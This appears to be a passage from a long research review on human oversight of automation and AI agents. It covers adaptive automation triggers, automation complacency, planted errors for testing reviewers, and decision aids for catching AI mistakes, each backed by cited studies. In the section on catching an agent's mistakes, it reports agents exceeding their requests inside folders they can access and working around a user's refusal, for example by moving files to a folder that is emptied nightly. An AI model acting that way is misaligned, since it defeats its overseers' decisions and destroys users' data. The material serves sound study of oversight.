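Compared with slowing them all day, the gauge saves 348 minutes of waiting but leaves 6 minutes of overload without help. It is the better choice if:

348c > 6b, so b < 58c

If slowing the agents costs $10 a minute, the gauge is the best of the three options when slowing them prevents a loss of between $73 and $580 per overloaded minute. The company should let the agents run at full speed if the loss prevented is below that range, and slow them all day if it is above. These figures exclude the cost of the sensors.

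### Help triggered by mistakes

An overseer's mistakes show more directly than her pulse or brain waves that she needs help. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used mistakes to trigger the automation in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Sixteen people each had to identify targets found by a drone, help a ground robot past obstacles, answer radio calls and notice when a symbol on the map changed position.

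Each mission lasted about five minutes. In the manual condition, participants had no help. In the fixed condition, software took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive condition, it did so at the same moment, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map. After the halfway point, the results were:

| Measure | No help | Fixed help | Performance-triggered help |
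|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of help were clearly better than none. Performance-triggered help was also significantly better than fixed help for noticing changes and reducing workload, but not for answering questions about the situation. The paper gives the improvement in change detection over fixed help as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Calculating it from the paper's other percentages gives about 35%.

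The advantage over fixed help is hard to explain, because the two conditions were almost identical in practice. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the software took over at the same point as in the fixed condition. Leaving out the people who had not needed help did not change the results. Neither better timing nor withholding help from people who were coping can therefore explain the difference. It may have been due to chance or to some unnoticed difference between the conditions. The experiment is good evidence for automating target identification, but it only weakly supports using performance as the trigger.

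Four map changes are also too few to measure someone's performance reliably. A person who notices half of all changes has a 31% chance of noticing at most one of the first four, and the software would then take over. More events would give a better estimate but delay the help. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to respond, which may be too slow for a real mission.

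The engineer's employer could measure her performance by planting errors, but each one uses some of the attention the system is supposed to protect.

### Sensors or a switch

If operators can turn on help themselves, using a sensor to trigger it is worthwhile only if that works better than relying on their judgement. *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* compares the two approaches in a simulation of several remotely piloted aircraft. In one condition, physiological signals switched on automation and visual cues. In another, operators switched on the same aids themselves, and in a third, they had no aids. Each participant did three days of testing within a week, and the researchers measured the proportion of targets successfully engaged.

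The conditions did not differ significantly on the first two days. On the third, operators did best with physiological activation. The researchers attribute this to operator and system having adapted to each other. Operators may have learned what the automation would do, while the software learned more about their signals. If so, experiments that last an hour or two will underestimate what such systems can do.

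That is a reasonable explanation, but the advantage appeared on only one day. If there were no real differences and each day's test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in three independent tests would be about 14%. A study lasting several weeks could show whether the advantage grows, stays the same or disappears, and whether people lose the habit of judging for themselves when they need help. For a company that wants to help its engineers next week, a button is easier to start with, since two days of practice gave sensors no clear advantage over it.

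### How the automation takes over

Even a well-timed takeover can leave an operator confused about who is doing what. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army report dated November 2025, studied this problem with 24 qualified Army aviators. The pilots did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving target centred and managing fuel.

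A model of workload triggered the automation. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks, so the software could look up the demand at any moment and predict it five seconds ahead. They chose this method to avoid what they called the "current technically infeasible portions" of adaptive automation, such as turning noisy body signals into decisions. Their study came 18 years after Wilson and Russell's drone experiment.

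When the predicted workload was too high, the software chose the task whose automation would reduce it the most. In the voluntary condition, a switch turned red to suggest handing over that task, and the pilot decided whether to do so. In the forced condition, the software took over the task automatically. The "opaque" display showed only the switches, while the "transparent" one also showed the estimated workload, the thresholds for action and some settings. Each pilot spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations of condition and display.

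| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Time spent watching the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

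The clearest result is that pilots understood the situation better when they decided on the handovers themselves. Their scores rose by 0.15 with the opaque display and 0.25 with the transparent one. This makes sense, because a person who has just handed over the radio is likely to remember it. A smaller drawback was that pilots were slightly worse at reporting details such as which warning lights were on, perhaps because considering each suggestion took some of their attention.

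Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the transparent display raised workload, and they recommend showing such information only on request or in training. Their evidence for the increase is a combined measure of performance, body signals and ratings, but the pilots' own workload ratings hardly differed between the displays. They attribute the increase partly to poorer multitasking and monitoring with the transparent display, yet their averages for both are better with that display. They also say the opaque display helped pilots anticipate events, although average anticipation scores were much lower with it. The case against transparent displays is therefore much weaker than the case for voluntary handovers.

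An extra panel can increase workload, but the increase may be justified when the panel's information changes a decision, as with Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen. A panel showing the pilot's own estimated workload is less likely to justify the increase than one that explains what the machine is about to do.

The report concludes that voluntary handovers left pilots' trust better calibrated, meaning closer to the level the automation's reliability warranted. The main evidence is that pilots spent less time watching tasks they had chosen to hand over, especially the fuel task. Their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Less watching may be efficient, but the researchers had set the automation to score only about 80% on most tasks, so pilots had good reason to monitor it. Showing that trust was well calibrated would require varying the automation's reliability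 and testing whether pilots watched it more closely when it was less reliable.

The study had no condition without automation and no yoked group, so it can't show whether adapting to workload helped. It is more useful for deciding what should happen after the trigger. For the engineer, it supports a message that offers to hold routine requests for ten minutes and lets her accept or refuse.

### When help switches itself off

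When help works, it lowers the reading that triggered it, which can cause the system to withdraw the help too soon. Suppose the engineer's gauge reads 0.7 during a busy period, and the system holds back routine requests whenever the reading is above 0.6. Her load falls to 0.5 at the next reading, so the system releases the requests and her load returns to 0.7. The system then holds requests back again. This repeated switching, which engineers call *oscillation*, means she gets help only half the time even though her work hasn't changed.

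Prinzel's system used a single threshold, and under the normal rule it switched the tracking task an average of 69 times in 16 minutes, or about once every 14 seconds. Switching this often may be tolerable when the task is to keep a circle on a cross, which a person can resume at a glance. It would be useless for reviewing a script, because the engineer would lose the task before she finished reading.

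A common solution is to use two thresholds, one for switching the help on and a lower one for switching it off. Let *u* be the engineer's load without help and *h* the amount by which help reduces it. The help comes on when *u* is above T(on), and her load then falls to *u* − *h*. To prevent the help from switching itself off while *u* stays the same, the lower threshold must satisfy:

T(off) ≤ T(on) − h

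In the example, help reduces her load by 0.2, so the system should withdraw it only when the reading falls below 0.4. At a reading of 0.5, the help stays on. If the work then eases until her load without help would be 0.55, the reading falls to 0.35 and the help ends.

In practice, designers don't know exactly how much relief each person will get, and readings fluctuate, so they need a wider gap between the thresholds. The help then lasts longer than necessary. With a lower threshold of 0.2, the system would keep holding back requests until the load she would have without help fell below 0.4. She would also see it behave differently at the same reading, depending on whether help was already on. Morrison and colleagues noted that DARPA's prototypes could confuse users in this way.

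Vogl and colleagues used separate upper and lower limits in their workload model, and in the voluntary condition the pilot also decided when to take a task back. Wilson and Russell's version that left the help on avoided oscillation completely, but the drones stayed slow after the operator had caught up. The engineer's system could instead hold routine requests for a fixed ten minutes and then prompt her to choose whether to take them back. It would need to release them gradually, because ten minutes of requests arriving at once could overload her again.

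## Why do people stop checking reliable automation, and can augmentation prevent it?

Holding back routine requests gives the engineer time to check the rest, but she may spend that time on something else. If her agent has been right for months, she has little reason to expect a mistake in the next request. *Automation complacency* is when someone who has come to rely on a system checks it too little, and it is more likely when the system works well.

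### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer ran the process and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers often automated a task because they considered human operators unreliable. They then left the operators to watch the computer and do the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

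The computer is hard to watch because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, which is why the company installed it. Nobody can check its decisions one by one as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the engineer's agent reads 200 log files before it proposes a restart, she can't repeat that analysis before she approves it.

Taking over is even harder. Skills fade without practice, and an operator usually has to step in when the process is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. The operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an engineer whose AI agent wakes her at three in the morning doesn't have that time.

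Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a program on one of the engineer's servers gradually uses up memory, and the agent restarts the program whenever it slows down. The website stays up and nobody investigates, until the program fills the memory faster than restarts can clear it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and watch for unusual changes themselves.

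Making the operator do something at regular intervals doesn't guarantee attention either. Plants used to require operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

### Two ways to stop noticing

Performance on a monitoring task tends to fall over time, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an alarm has to do the basic monitoring. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, and people also stop checking an alarm that has worked for years.

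Monitoring automation can be demanding. In a more recent experiment, people watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, did worse when hazards were harder to predict, and reported high workload and stress. Someone who misses an alert late in a shift may therefore be exhausted from monitoring rather than drowsy.

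Complacency can appear in people who are busy and wide awake. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments, each with four 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the software detected stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

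After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability caught far fewer of its misses than those using automation with variable reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both conditions. People therefore missed failures because they had other tasks to do and the software seemed to be handling the automated one, not because the display was too hard to read or half an hour was too long to watch it.

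Parasuraman and Manzey developed this explanation in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. When several tasks compete for attention, people give less of it to the automated one. The review connects complacency with automation bias, which leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag (*omission errors*) and to follow wrong advice (*commission errors*). Experts and novices both make these errors, whether they work alone or in teams. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so the European rule that overseers must remain aware of the bias may not protect them from it.

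### When skipping a check makes sense

Giving less attention to a reliable machine is often sensible. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, and *d* the probability that a check detects the fault. A check that costs *c* is worthwhile if:

pdL > c

Suppose the engineer's time is worth $60 an hour and a check takes a minute, so each check costs $1. One restart in a hundred is a mistake that costs $50, and checking catches 80% of these mistakes. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $50, or 40 cents, which is less than it costs, so she is right to skip it.

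Now suppose that one deletion in 10,000 destroys data worth $200,000. Checking a deletion saves an average of $16, so she should check every one. But nine in ten engineers who checked their first 1,000 deletions would find nothing wrong and have reason to think they had wasted nearly 17 hours.

Complacency is dangerous when failures are rare and severe, because people learn from experience and most people have never seen the failure that justifies checking. Each check also takes the engineer's own time, while her employer bears most of the loss from a missed failure.

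Checking everything doesn't solve the problem, because a check's value depends on how likely the reviewer is to catch a dangerous action. Late in their sessions, Anthropic's testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands. If the engineer's detection rate falls from 80% to 5%, checking a deletion saves $1 on average, which is what the check costs. Asking the engineer to approve harmless restarts as well can therefore make checking deletions almost worthless.

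### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people pay less attention to a machine that does more, they should cope worse when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a step or took over a later step, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

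For each experiment, they calculated a correlation between the amount of automation and the scores. The correlation ranges from −1, if more automation always went with a lower score, to 1, if it always went with a higher one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
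| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. It seemed much stronger when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This suggests that the engineer should let her agent list unused databases but decide for herself which to delete. However, only two of the experiments that crossed the boundary measured recovery from failure, and the same three researchers ran both, so the −0.90 is a fragile estimate. The boundary is still a plausible place to keep a person involved.

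Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures with software doing none, some or most of the work. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse and scored better on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

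Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the valve had failed but the software had not, and software that keeps working during an emergency may well help people manage it. They also objected that the awareness measure covered which readings were important, not their current values, and that the study didn't measure routine performance. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

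Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They had already argued more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so designers can't deduce from laboratory results how people will perform in a power station.

The point about the valve matters most for AI oversight. If a disk breaks and the agent correctly helps the engineer replace it, she is in the position of the nuclear operators, and more automation may be good for her. But if the agent has misread the logs, she is in the situation the lumberjack model describes, which the simulator study didn't test. Wickens and colleagues also cite aviation accident reports, which often mention lost situation awareness but leave out the flights on which the crew noticed the problem in time, so they can't show how often automation leads to a bad recovery. The size of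 the effect for experts doing real work is still unknown.

### Catching an agent's mistakes

With ordinary approval prompts, catch rates in the 2026 experiments ranged from 13.6% to about 60%. The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's test, which most resembles ordinary work because a single bad command appeared among many harmless ones. The highest comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a roughly 15-minute study that asked people to answer carefully and to treat the AI like a new assistant. Few people would stay that careful with an assistant they had used for a year.

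People review less carefully outside the laboratory. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is small, but incident reports show the same problem. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weak or missing user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a long record of approvals doesn't show that the user trusts the agent, because people often approve out of habit. An agent that learned the engineer's preferences from such a record could treat her inattentive approvals as standing permission. The software practitioners in that study also described agents that did more than they were asked, but only inside folders they already had access to, where no prompt would appear. And agents are designed to look for another way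 when a user refuses a request. If the engineer refuses to let her agent delete a folder, it might propose moving the contents to a temporary folder that the server empties every night, and she has to recognise that this would delete the files too.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often while still limiting what the AI can do. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system called ConLeash, in which "Always Allow" applies only within a boundary, such as one project folder. Users granted standing permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the ordinary version, where the same button gave unlimited use of the tool. They dealt with fewer prompts as a result, and a careless click could do less harm even if they remained complacent.

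Professionals also follow bad advice in fields they know well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the fault was in front of them. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group gave the correct rating 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those rates fell to 20% and 46%, so experience helped considerably but still left the experts wrong more than half the time.

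### Losing the skill to notice

If experience protects people from an AI's errors, they lose some of that protection when the AI takes over the work that gave them practice. When Bainbridge wrote about automated plants in 1983, the people monitoring them had once run them by hand. She warned that the systems were "riding on their skills", which the next generation would not have. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people develop this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results.

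The World Economic Forum article applies the argument to AI with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI instead of writing them. The lawyer can still spot a wrong date but may become worse at noticing that a necessary clause is missing. This is a reasonable worry, though the article offers no measurements of it.

In 2025, researchers reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the colon. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed, and the data covered only a few months before and after the change. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, though fewer than before,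 so occasional unaided practice may not be enough to keep the skill.

Skill loss and complacency need different remedies. A complacent engineer can find the fault once something prompts her to look, but an engineer who has lost the skill can still approve it however long she looks, and an attention sensor won't detect that she lacks the skill.

### Handing the work back

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The operators might have welcomed the manual control. At one automated plant she knew, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

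Parasuraman and two colleagues tested the idea in 1996 using the same kind of flight simulator as the 1993 study. Participants again steered and managed fuel while software monitored the engines. After 40 minutes, all groups were catching few of the software's failures. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. A second group did so only if its members had been performing poorly. When the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more failures than people whose automation had stayed on throughout.

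This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, and it required no sensors, since the first group's ten minutes came at a fixed time for everyone. The engineer's employer could do the same by having her diagnose one fault each day before she sees the agent's answer, which would also give her practice in the skill she needs for reviewing. But the experiment measured only the rest of that session, so it doesn't show how often people need to repeat the exercise.

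Some tasks don't allow manual practice. A crew can't practise shooting down supersonic missiles by hand during an attack, and nobody could take over Knight's 1,500 trades a second. A simulator can help, but only with failures that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar faults, and noted as a final irony that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

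### Planting errors and varying reliability

Another way to make checking worthwhile is to ensure that people sometimes find something. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. An employer could insert fake dangerous commands among the agent's requests that do nothing if the engineer approves them.

Planted errors also let the employer estimate how many real ones get through. Suppose it plants 20 over several months and the engineer catches 12, or 60%. She also catches 6 real errors. If real errors are about as hard to spot, those 6 are 60% of the total, so there were about 10, and 4 got past her. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real errors between about 7 and 17. Errors that nobody thought to plant may also be harder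 to spot than the planted ones.

The proportion of planted errors matters. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 5 of the 20 permission questions included unnecessary data requests. That proportion is practical for studying decisions, but an engineer who found a fault in every fourth request would soon stop using the agent. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate for this reason. She cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

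Planting one error in every 50 requests would be easier to tolerate, because at her earlier rate of 54 requests an hour, the engineer would see about one an hour. If the agent made a real mistake once in 1,000 requests and she was equally good at spotting both kinds, about 95% of the errors she caught would still be planted. She might start to treat a real emergency as another test, so the system should tell her immediately after each decision whether it was one.

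A stranger remedy, suggested by the 1993 experiment, is to vary the automation's reliability. People checked better when it varied, but they also had more faults to catch whenever it was low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steady system misses 10% of faults and the person catches 40% of those, so 6% of all faults get through. If a variable system misses an average of 25% and the person catches 80% of those, 5% get through. The person's catch rate has doubled, but the overall result has hardly improved. A sensible company wouldn't make its agent worse for so small a gain, but it could vary the engineer's role instead, for example by asking her to write the plan on some days and review the agent's plan on others.

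Better warnings may help when the machine can detect the danger. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 people a vest that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle or drone was approaching. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and their workload no higher. But the hazards appeared about ten seconds into each trial, so nobody had time to become bored or complacent. People's ratings of their own awareness also partly reflect their confidence. Finally, the simulator had the location of every hazard. In real use, the vest would not vibrate for a hazard that its sensors missed, and the wearer might have stopped watching the screens.

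### Sensing vigilance in air traffic control

The most direct test of augmentation against this problem gives work back to a person whose attention is fading, whereas adaptive automation usually takes work away from an overloaded one. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tried this with 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers, all men, in a simulation based on traffic at Munich airport.

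At the high level of automation, software issued most of the commands and resolved conflicts between aircraft, while the controller watched. At the low level, the controller had to accept each aircraft by hand and deal with conflicts. The display highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles (about 22 seconds at 250 knots) without him looking at it. It also showed him questions about the traffic.

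The system used an EEG index of vigilance to choose between the two levels of automation. The researchers calibrated the index for each controller with 15 minutes of passive monitoring. They asked him two questions in the first five minutes, which they counted as high vigilance, and nothing in the last five, which they counted as low vigilance. During the test, the system reviewed the index every five minutes and lowered the automation if vigilance had mostly been low. Each controller worked through one 45-minute scenario with this system and one with high automation throughout, in random order.

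| Measure | High automation throughout | Automation adapted to vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance index (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in the index from the first five minutes to the last five | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Workload rating | 38 | 43 |

The first two differences were clearly significant (p ≈ 0.002). Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with the adaptive system (p = 0.045). The differences in workload and in how often their minds wandered were not significant.

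These results show that the system changed what the controllers were doing, but not that it made them better at noticing the automation's mistakes, because the study didn't measure how well they did their job. Di Flumeri and colleagues explain that measuring performance was impossible when the software handled everything. But they could have planted a few conflicts that the software failed to resolve and counted how many the controllers caught.

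The EEG result is also partly circular. The researchers calibrated the index to distinguish a period with questions from a period without them, and the low level of automation brought the questions back. Giving commands also produces different brain activity from watching, whether or not the person is scrutinising anything. The eye-tracking result has a similar weakness. At the low level, controllers had to accept new aircraft by hand, so they looked at them sooner. They also made fewer fixations per second, which the researchers interpret as more careful looking, but they could just as easily have interpreted more fixations that way.

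The study also doesn't show that the sensor was necessary, because it had no comparison group whose automation changed at random times or on a schedule. Di Flumeri and colleagues recommend a randomly triggered comparison for future work. A scheduled comparison is just as important, because in the 1996 experiment ten minutes of manual work at a fixed time was enough to improve checking. The system was also slow, with five minutes between reviews. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers about 21 nautical miles in that time.

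### Underload, wakefulness and scrutiny

A system that relieves overload could leave the engineer with too little to do, but a short period of relief is unlikely to. In the 1993 experiment, people whose only task was monitoring did it well for half an hour at a time. Taking away competing work for ten minutes should therefore help her check what remains, as long as she doesn't fill the gap with other work. Relief becomes risky if it continues for hours, or if the system takes away the same task so often that she forgets how to do it. Partial automation also doesn't always lower workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers' workload similar to that of manual driving.

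A system that tried to prevent both overload and underload would also have to distinguish drowsiness from effort, since theta waves can strengthen with either. In response to the same change in the signal, the workload system of Aricò and colleagues could take work away from a controller, while the vigilance system could give him more. Counting the requests in the queue would often resolve the ambiguity, since an engineer with two requests an hour is unlikely to be overloaded by them.

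Complacency is harder for sensors to detect. The people who missed failures in the 1993 study were busy steering and managing fuel, so a vigilance gauge would probably have rated them, correctly, as alert. An eye tracker would be more useful here than EEG because it could show that they hadn't looked at the engine display. But it can't show whether an engineer who stares at a command for ten seconds is working out what it will do or thinking about something else.

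A question about the content comes closer to testing scrutiny. Before a deletion, the system could ask the engineer which backup she would use to restore the data. Being awake isn't enough to answer that, and she may discover that there is no backup. Asking such questions before every restart would only create another habit, so the system should save them for actions she can't undo.

An employer could test fairly easily whether a vigilance sensor adds anything to such questions. One group of engineers would get manual work whenever the sensor detected fading attention, a second would get the same amount on a fixed schedule, and a third would get none. The employer would plant the same errors for all three groups and count the misses. If the first group caught no more errors than the second, the employer could use a timer instead of the sensor.

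## Do decision aids help people catch an AI's errors?

The engineer can't catch a fault that nothing on her screen reveals, even with her full attention. Decision aids can pick out what she should look at, summarise the AI's work, attach a confidence score to it, explain it or criticise it. Some withhold the AI's answer until she has given her own.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an AI's errors with little help. In the study, 36 programmers each did six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the faults they caught from those they missed, and eye movements did so unreliably.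 Time spent on the task was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment described the problem, which is a very simple decision aid. Participants readily noticed these faults, but the aid made them more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

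### How people and AI do together

Studies of decision aids usually compare people who have the aid with people who don't. A stricter test also compares the aided people with the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied that test to 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved on the better of the two when that was the person, but did worse when it was the AI. This is discouraging for oversight, because companies tend to give an AI the work it is good at.

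The pattern is the same with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. They still trailed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task and when the AI explained itself. These are correlations between studies that differed in many other ways, so they don't show that explanations caused the improvement.

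We can also learn little about rare disasters from the averages. A person and an AI together may score slightly lower than the AI alone but still be safer if the person prevents the one deletion that would ruin the company. But comparing the pair with the AI alone is a useful test for any aid, because an engineer who only makes the AI's decisions worse isn't providing oversight.

### Choosing what to review

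An aid saves the most time when it lets the reviewer skip most of the material. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI that checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by another AI. The fact-checker assessed each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Sending people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3% and spared them 85% of the checking.

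This works only for errors the AI is unsure about. Judging from the figures, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, so more than half of its errors never reached people.

An aid that flags too much saves little time. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI judges checked AI-generated video advertisements for faults and flagged 70% of scenes. The flags seemed to counteract fading attention. One reviewer reviewed the same 60 advertisements with and without flags. Without flags, the reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first third of the advertisements and 12% in the last third. With flags, the figures were 61% and 59%. But nobody had independently established which scenes were faulty, so the steadier marking could reflect better checking or just agreement with the AI.

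Choosing what to review can also make the work more bearable. In the exam-marking workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred looking for the AI's weak points and borderline answers to checking everything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing a teaching chatbot's conversations with 159 students. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, but they still doubted whether their corrections mattered, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the chatbot only once.

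### Summaries, confidence scores and explanations

A summary saves reading time but can leave out the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting the work of a Microsoft agent that searches the web. Twelve people judging its finished answers recognised 39% of the wrong ones with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. With the flowchart, people accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. The checklist took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are only a rough guide.

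The researchers then added the checklist to the agent's full log and tested it on 12 other people. Accuracy was 77%, hardly different from 73% with the ordinary log. People who found an error did so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick.

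Summaries can work well when reviewers can easily check them against a source. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant for people who check whether a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. When reviewers used the assistant and its citations, their accuracy improved by 6.0% and their review time fell by more than 25%.

An AI's explanations and confidence scores can help people when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output for the sentences it was unsure about. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Adding confidence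 scores didn't prevent this, even though the scores were fairly accurate.

Raters did best when they saw only the search results and quoted evidence. This improved their accuracy when the AI was right (79.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Giving raters this evidence and sending them only the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, better than people or AI alone. In a later round, the raters had become more skilled and the evidence no longer helped. The version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now made them less accurate. An employer that tests an aid on new staff may therefore miss that it harms experienced ones.

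Effort explains some of the differences between these results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. That may be why explanations can be useful for software warnings. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), explanations cut the average time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. An engineer can quickly check an explanation that points to a line of code, but if an AI agent says a database is safe to delete because nobody needs it, she has to ask other people whether that's true.

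Another approach is to show evidence for and against each option. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this with people reporting illegal online content. People shown this evidence decided more slowly and less accurately than people given conventional explanations (82.0% compared with 86.7%), but wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy by less. Nearly right suggestions were the most harmful with either method. For the engineer, such a suggestion might be a command that deletes the correct folder on the wrong server.

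### Critics and debates

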